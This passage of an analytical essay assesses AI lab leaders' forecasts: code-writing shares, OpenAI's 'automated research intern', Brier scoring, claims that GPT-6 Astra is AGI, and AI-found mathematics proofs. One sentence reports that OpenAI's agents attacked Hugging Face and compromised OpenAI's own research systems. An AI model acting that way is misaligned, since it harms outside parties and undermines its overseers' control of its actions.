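Those figures count lines that engineers merge into the company's shared code. AI's share is higher if you also count scripts that someone runs once and throws away, and Redwood thought it was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Suppose engineers and an AI system each write 50,000 lines that get merged, and the AI system also writes 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts. The AI system would then have written half of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

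Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. This episode worried Redwood more than the failed prediction did, and it advised people not to rely much on Amodei's off-the-cuff statements unless Anthropic supports them with something more precise.

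The prediction was early but not badly wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Redwood had guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months, and 15 months had now passed, so even that guess may have been slightly optimistic. Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, concedes that Amodei was closer to the truth than expected.

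But a company can write 90% of its code with AI without getting ten times as much done. Redwood guessed that engineers at that point would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code that has little value. A commenter thought a fourfold gain was more likely. So even if the prediction had come true on time, it would have been weak evidence that AI was about to take over Anthropic's research.

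Amodei's bigger prediction is still open. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Clark, another Anthropic founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. The post puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

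At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his nickname for powerful AI, would arrive. He said that if the technology stalled instead, people could spend the next ten years laughing at him.

Clark's forecast of May 2026 suggests that Anthropic may have become less confident. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028 you would more likely than not be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and have it do so completely on its own. A datacenter full of researchers better than Nobel Prize winners could presumably do that fairly quickly. If Clark still expected such a datacenter in early 2027, he would probably have given a figure much higher than 60% for nearly two years later.

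In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he wasn't sure he would have predicted how well it would do at code. An error of a year or two is excellent for a forecast ten years ahead, but it is about as long as the whole forecast period when the prediction looks only six months or two years ahead.

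### The automated research intern

OpenAI's target for an "automated research intern" is the best test so far of whether a lab can build what it says it will. Altman announced the target in a livestream in October 2025. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028, and he called these goals the core of its research programme. He also wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" at this.

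On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of those measurements show how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top 10% were each using more than $7,000. For every day a person worked, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

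*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a full day to the total, even if its experiment was unnecessary.

Other measurements are closer to research itself. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had far more computing power by then. They also asked for less technical help in one of the main internal channels. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, because so few people came.

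The most relevant measurement is how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used another AI system to judge this and found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which was probably unavoidable but may have inflated the success rates, since research involves many such tasks.

The agents also needed a lot of supervision. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI said that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on complex tasks, and that researchers seldom used them for high-level planning. These tasks would also have taken a person at most one working day, whereas OpenAI defined its intern as able to do tasks that take a few days.

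Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. Nobody outside the company can check the result. The article also points out the definition's limits: the tasks are well defined and last days instead of months, and a person directs the work. It concludes that a system needing this much help is a very good tool.

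That description would also fit many human interns, so it doesn't show that OpenAI missed its target. OpenAI also published facts that a company trying to exaggerate would have left out, such as the number of interventions and a warning that research probably isn't speeding up as much as the usage figures might suggest. OpenAI has most likely built something a reasonable person could call a research intern. But it defined the term in the same post where it declared success, and it might well have failed to meet a stricter definition, such as one that required most day-long tasks to succeed without help.

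Gear Live suggests ignoring the measurements and watching whether OpenAI releases better models more quickly than before. This would be harder to fake, but OpenAI keeps buying more computing power, so its models could improve faster even if the agents contributed little.

The next target is much more ambitious, and OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards it. Kahn interprets the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as a system that can choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In its September post, OpenAI describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", which leaves open how much supervision would be too much. If OpenAI wants outsiders to believe in 2028 that it has met the target, it could choose a set of month-long research projects now, specify how much help is allowed, and have someone else grade the results.

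OpenAI could also deliberately miss its March 2028 date for an automated researcher. In the summer of 2026 it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. Pachocki, its chief scientist, has since written that he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI misses the date, outsiders will need to find out whether it couldn't build the system or decided to wait.

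### How to score a forecast

Weather forecasters have a simple way to score predictions that come with a probability. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. You write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the difference between that and the probability:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one. If Clark's figure is exactly 60%, he will score (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, if an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028, and (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36, if none does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

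A single score doesn't mean much, because even a good forecaster's 60% predictions should be wrong four times in ten. The average over many forecasts is more useful. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, and five happen. The five successes score 0.01 each and the five failures score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.41. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored better, with an average of 0.25.

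Only three of the 18 predictions in the table, those from Legg, Hassabis (2026) and Clark, include a numerical probability. None of their deadlines has passed, so nobody can calculate a proper Brier score for the lab leaders yet.

You can sometimes guess what probability a speaker had in mind. Redwood took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean he thought AI was about 65% likely to be writing 90% of code within six months. Since that didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. But words like "may" cover too wide a range of probabilities to score this way. A failed prediction would score 0.04 if Altman's "may" meant 20%, and 0.49 if it meant 70%.

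Many predictions also don't specify a clear event, but some do. Victor Taelin, who runs a small AI company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that it would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward, during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts posted on a web forum, marks both predictions as false, which gives McLau a Brier score (squared error) of 0.36.

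Under the Brier score, a forecaster gets no credit for being nearly right, which is an important weakness for AI forecasts. If AI starts writing 90% of Anthropic's code a year later than Amodei predicted, his score is the same as if it never had. The remedy is to ask for probabilities for several dates. A forecaster who gave 30% within six months, 60% within a year and 90% within two years would be scored on all three, and would be penalized less for predicting slightly too early than for being completely wrong.

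### The sceptics' record

Sceptics and professional forecasters have made mistakes at least as large as the lab leaders', mostly in the opposite direction. The clearest case is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament that asked how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it a 2.3% chance on average, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores for this question would be 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for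 warning about rapid AI progress, had put the chance at somewhat more than 16%.

Forecasters had made a similar mistake a year earlier. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid a group of them to predict the best score an AI system would get on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

Well-known sceptics did no better with some of their claims.

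- In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, however powerful it was. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year.
- In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm in March 2023.

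The psychologist Gary Marcus, probably the labs' most persistent critic, has done better with narrower predictions. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten hard tasks for AI, and Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this prediction as correct and finds that AI systems could perhaps manage one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension.

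Predicting that something won't happen this year is an easier way to get a good record. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance each year for ten years, and it arrives in the tenth. The sceptic's Brier score is 0.0001 for each of the first nine years and 0.98 for the last, an average of about 0.10. That looks much better than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, even though the sceptic gave no useful warning that AGI was coming. A forecaster who said 10% every year would have given AGI ten times the probability, but would average 0.09, only slightly better than the sceptic.

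A sceptic's string of correct predictions for single years isn't much evidence against AGI by 2035. Sceptics who said "never", as LeCun did, made riskier predictions, which are a much better test of their theories.

### Which predictions can you rely on?

People who publish forecasts with clear criteria and grade them afterwards still get a lot wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. It has graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, that rate is hard to judge without a probability for each prediction.

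The lab leaders' predictions seem to have been most reliable for work that a computer does and somebody can check quickly, such as writing code or proving theorems. Amodei was too early about code, but probably by only about a year, while the superforecasters who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance were far too pessimistic. The labs' early access to new models also helps them most when they are predicting this kind of work.

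Predictions about how AI would change other companies were less accurate. Altman knew in January 2025 what OpenAI's agents could do, but he had no special knowledge of the managers, customers and lawyers who also affect how much a bank or hospital produces with those agents.

Revenue is a partial exception. In December 2024, a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence answered eleven survey questions about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, including five about benchmark scores and one about revenue. The forecaster somewhat overestimated progress on the benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. Companies were evidently willing to pay for AI before anyone could show that it had changed their output.

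Predictions of AGI by name have the worst record. Only two in the table have passed their deadlines, both made by Musk, and both failed. These predictions combine the problems of the others, because AGI includes work that nobody can check quickly, and the people predicting it often don't say what would count as AGI.

OpenAI's target of March 2028 and Clark's forecast for the end of that year are somewhere in between. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and agents already do a lot of both. The rest is deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right. According to OpenAI's own figures from August, researchers hand over much more of the coding and experiments than of these decisions. If the pattern of the last few years continues, AI systems will probably be doing nearly all of the coding and routine experiments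 by around 2028, and the labs' dates for full automation will be too early.

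## Has the aim already been reached, as some executives say?

It depends on which definition of AGI you use. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. Neither said what he meant by AGI.

Astra is an extremely capable model, but the public evidence doesn't show that it meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter. It would meet some looser definitions, but so would models several years old.

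### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes a firmer statement from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that he also left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

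When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Android Authority, 2026) points out that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. So Brockman, its president, was giving his own opinion, and OpenAI could easily distance itself from it.

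Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

His colleagues gave different answers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thought in August that the company was about 20% short of AGI, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). Altman was then predicting that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. If Brockman is right about Astra, that prediction came true within days, but Altman hasn't treated it that way. He recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era'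 is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports.

Huang was blunter, writing in a post that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) connects the post to Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang promised 400,000 more. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

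But Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). In August he told investors this was true "for many tasks". If AGI had been achieved by March, Astra can't have been the first to achieve it in September, unless Huang meant something different each time.

He probably did. In March he talked about an AI that could create a $1 billion company, but Fortune (2026) couldn't find that benchmark in his September post. He has also put the chance of thousands of AI agents building another Nvidia at zero, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that Astra could theoretically build a billion-dollar company, but that this is "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen.

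### How researchers replied

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the labs, answered Huang within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said nobody has a stable enough definition of AGI to judge whether Astra has reached it. Her point is as good a reason to reject a confident denial as it is to reject Brockman's claim.

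Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Most people couldn't do everything Goertzel can, so his assessment is less of a criticism if the standard for AGI is the average person.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, accepts that Huang's claim looked more like marketing than measurement. But it accuses independent experts of raising the standard for AGI whenever AI improves. Its example is Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI in 2025 and then answered Huang with a harder test.

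The definition of AGI has also become easier to meet. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* says that AGI originally meant a computer that could do any task a person could, including fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field switched to narrower definitions. Astra clearly wouldn't qualify under the original definition, because it is software and can't fix a car.

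Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) argues that no model has reached AGI, because the controversy would have disappeared if one had. This argument would work if everyone meant the same thing by AGI, but people who disagree about its meaning could go on arguing however good the models get.

### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, the term "AGI" had legal consequences in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, in a deal that excluded AGI. OpenAI explained on its website that Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI technology", and that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI.

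The clause was meant to stop an investor from controlling AGI, which was supposed to benefit everyone. But it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. Microsoft would have found it hard to trust a declaration by OpenAI's board, because OpenAI could have gained from a false one.

The two companies partly dealt with this in 2023 by agreeing on the $100 billion profit test. The Information reported the agreement in 2024. The figure was roughly the most that OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft, could earn under limits on their returns. The test protected Microsoft well because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year.

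The profit test measured the wrong thing, although profit is much easier to check than general intelligence. A narrow system might pass just by being brilliant at selling advertisements, while competition might keep prices so low that a system able to do every job in the world would fail.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if they counted as AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or sooner if the panel verified AGI. Verification would also end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

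The plan for a panel of independent judges was the closest anybody has come to an official procedure for deciding whether AGI exists. A great deal of money would have depended on their verdict. But the announcement left out the hardest part, which was who would sit on the panel and what definition they would use.

The companies never used the AGI trigger. In 2026 they replaced it with a fixed term, according to Huxiu. They had an ordinary business reason to do so, because it is hard to plan around a contract that could change when a panel agrees on what counts as AGI.

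Still, the timing makes Brockman's remark less convincing. He announced the AGI era after the term had lost its legal effect, whereas OpenAI, of which he is president, never formally declared AGI while doing so could have cost Microsoft money and started a legal fight. But Astra was better than any model OpenAI had released before, so he may simply have changed his mind.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

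On September 10 the AGI Society, which organises the annual AGI conference, published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers have suggested over the years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It adds that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

There are plenty to choose from. These are some of the better-known ones.

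| Proposed test | What the machine has to do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Alan Turing, 1950) | Pass for a person in a written conversation | No |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain | No |
| Employment Test (Nils Nilsson) | Do the jobs people ordinarily do | For many jobs |
| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university, take classes and get a degree | Yes |
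| Coffee test | Go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee | Yes |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Reach a given level of skill across a wide range of mental tasks | No |

People often attribute the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A robot would have to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar machine and work out where the owner keeps the filters, so the test is harder than it sounds next to the others.

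For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra. Language models probably passed a version of Turing's test some time ago. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Hardly anyone concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI, although many people had treated the test as a good one until a machine could pass it.

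Astra's results on newer tests are very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using computer software and 41.4% on one called AutomationBench. A person who could do mathematics that well would be unlikely to struggle so much with routine software. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one test setup and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

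The society also warns against giving one model credit for another's work. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence about what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

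### Does Astra do most paid work?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company's GDPval benchmark compares AI systems with professionals on real tasks from dozens of occupations. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials omitted GDPval results. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, but those results would have been the most relevant to its own definition.

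The evidence on autonomy is mixed too. In a report on its automated research intern, published three days after Astra's release, OpenAI said its agents still needed a lot of human steering on complex tasks. Huxiu reports that Astra can finish jobs of about 12 hours on its own with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute jobs with an 80% success rate. Employers want a success rate well above 80% for most paid work.

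Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Shops run by people often lose money too, so one failure doesn't prove much, but running a shop is the kind of work the charter's definition includes.

Whether an AI system counts as AGI also depends on whether you measure work by hours or by wages. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system outperformed people at all computer work, which made up 40% of working hours but 55% of wages. It would be AGI if you counted wages but not if you counted hours. Johnson makes a related objection, that wages, regulation and institutions affect what counts as economically valuable. If nursing paid as well as software engineering, AGI would be further away, even though AI systems' abilities would be the same.

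Astra probably falls short on either count. Much paid work is physical, and on the rest, the public evidence shows a system that outperforms people at some tasks and needs supervision on many others. Brockman could make a better case that Astra can outperform people at most individual tasks on a computer. That may well be true, but the charter's standard requires more.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

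At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of their ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. The AGI Society says they regarded success on eight as strong evidence of the generality that the term "AGI" implies.

Some of the tasks are things ordinary people do, such as watching a new film and explaining its plot twists, or learning a new video game in a few hours. Others are professional work, including writing legal briefs without inventing cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last few, which are harder still, are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help.

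When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). That now looks a bit harsh. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to the video game task, and another task is converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which Astra did for Navier–Stokes. That task covers arbitrary proofs, though, and one proof doesn't show that Astra can do it reliably. A generous judge might still give Astra two out of ten, and perhaps a few more after proper testing.

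But eight is a very high bar. Three of the ten tasks require prize-level work, so an AI system has to manage at least one of those three to pass. Almost nobody could do that, and we don't usually say that people who haven't written a Pulitzer-calibre book lack general intelligence. Forrester has a point when it says that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

An earlier definition, which Marcus helped write, is easier to meet. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, using tests adapted from ones that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. An AI system could reach 100% without writing anything that deserved a prize, so it could be AGI by this definition but not by the other standard Marcus has supported.

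### Could an AI have been Einstein?

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, proposed another test in February 2026, which 程 describes. You give an AI system only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it can work out what Albert Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity, E = mc², and his explanations of the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion.

This test wouldn't work on Astra, because its training data already includes Einstein's work. Someone would have to train a new model entirely on old texts, excluding later footnotes and modern editions. There is far less writing from before 1901 than labs normally use for training, so if the model failed, the cause might be too little data rather than a method incapable of original thought.

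The test would also be harder for the AI than it was for Einstein. His paper on the photoelectric effect drew on experiments by Philipp Lenard, who showed in 1902 that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but doesn't give each of them more energy. A model trained on nothing after 1900 wouldn't have that result.

Hassabis is sensible to want a test of original thought, however. He thinks AGI must be capable of it, and that today's benchmarks mostly reward better performance on narrow tasks. A more practical test is whether AI systems discover things that nobody knows yet, since no training data can contain the answer. The Navier–Stokes proof is impressive evidence of this kind. But mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely, whereas Einstein had to notice that the problem might lie in the concept of time itself. Someone who thinks the ability to find the problem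 is what matters can reasonably say that AI hasn't yet demonstrated it.

### Perhaps it arrived in 2023

In an October 2023 essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already argued that AGI had arrived. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do almost any calculation, so we now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later generations to see those models as the first AGI in much the same way.

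Their main evidence was that language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the models learn by predicting the next word, and that doing this well takes a lot of knowledge about the world. He suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much wider set of abilities.

Musser notes that people don't work like this, because some people with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in a language model. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from less data.

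In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues make a different objection to a more recent *Nature* essay that also claimed AGI was here. They argue that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's position is at least consistent, since they define "general" and apply the definition without waiting for a product launch. But if AGI arrived in 2023, most of what people wanted to predict about it is still unknown, and calling GPT-4 "AGI" wouldn't help predict when AI will be able to do most jobs or run a research lab.

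### What this does to a forecast

Suppose there are five defensible definitions of AGI, and each has an independent 20% chance of being met by 2030. The chance that at least one is met is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so a lab that can choose its definition afterwards will probably be able to announce success. The chance that all five are met is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so a critic who can also choose afterwards will almost certainly be able to deny it.

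In reality the definitions overlap, so the gap would be smaller. But if a lab can declare its aim met whenever any one definition fits, and a critic can declare it unmet whenever any one doesn't, you learn very little from either. It is more useful to ask which definition the speaker used, and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

Forecasts have the same problem. In September 2026 Brockman suggested that AGI was already here, and a month later, according to 程, Hassabis said it was two or three years away. They may agree almost completely about what today's models can do. Averaging their dates would be pointless because they aren't forecasting the same event.

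This is a good reason to prefer narrower forecasts, such as OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI can define "researcher" loosely too, but not as loosely as "AGI".

People who run labs could reply that a goal doesn't have to be precise to be useful. Doctors have made great progress without an agreed definition of health, and Turing had to set aside the question of what intelligence is to propose his test. OpenAI's vague aim also seems to have helped it make the painful decision to cancel its video product, Sora. Brockman told Stratechery that the company wanted to "build one AGI, one system", and that it cancelled Sora because it couldn't make the product a priority.

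Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal, worry that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus. People think they are working towards the same thing, so they don't argue about what they should be building. This is a real problem, though it may not much affect a single company with a clear plan.

Outsiders can also learn more from the specific goals within the vague aim of building AGI. Brockman recalls that in November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, its founders imagined an AI system that would look at a screen and use a keyboard and mouse to do whatever people needed. Astra can now do a good deal of that. From its 72.6% on the software test, outsiders can get a fair idea of how much is left without first settling what AGI means.

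## What does evidence that does not rest on the labs' word show?

AI systems are now better than people at solving many open problems in mathematics, but when a research organisation tested them on its own everyday work, they didn't meet the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Neither finding depends on the labs' statements that they are building AGI.

AGI is probably close if the skills behind the proofs will soon spread to other kinds of work, but it could take much longer if those skills depend on answers that a computer can check.

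### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly the square root of *x*.

In October 2026 OpenAI proved a weaker version, which limits the error to roughly *x* to the power of 7/8. For primes below 10 quadrillion, that allows an error of about 100 trillion, whereas the full hypothesis allows about 100 million. Even so, one mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had found with Claude.

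Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long. Two days after its release, nobody understood it, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Mathematicians can trust it anyway because it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so a bad proof could pass only if the kernel had a bug, the proof relied on a hidden assumption, or the theorem wasn't quite the one people cared about.

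Volunteers checked for all of these problems within about a day. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge couldn't choose a convenient wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

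This is unusually good evidence because Anthropic's honesty doesn't affect it. Anyone with the files and a big enough computer can repeat the checks.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

One theorem, however famous, could be a fluke, so the number of other problems resolved around the same time is better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four.

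The ranking matters because it is easy to reach a high count by including obscure problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some changed only because somebody noticed an old solution. The 100 most-discussed problems in mathematics are unlikely to include many with overlooked solutions.

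For the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. This is evidence against another suspicion, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be found just by searching long enough.

The count doesn't measure how often AI fails. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems without saying how many others it had tried, and Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. For the company's next release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems it tried.

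The 6% success rate was on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI paid roughly $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution, which is less than most universities would pay a mathematician for a couple of months.

### Does mathematics carry over?

Mathematics could turn out like chess, which computers mastered without getting much closer to general intelligence. During training, a lab can have a computer check whether millions of attempted proofs are valid, but it can't check business strategies or novels that way.

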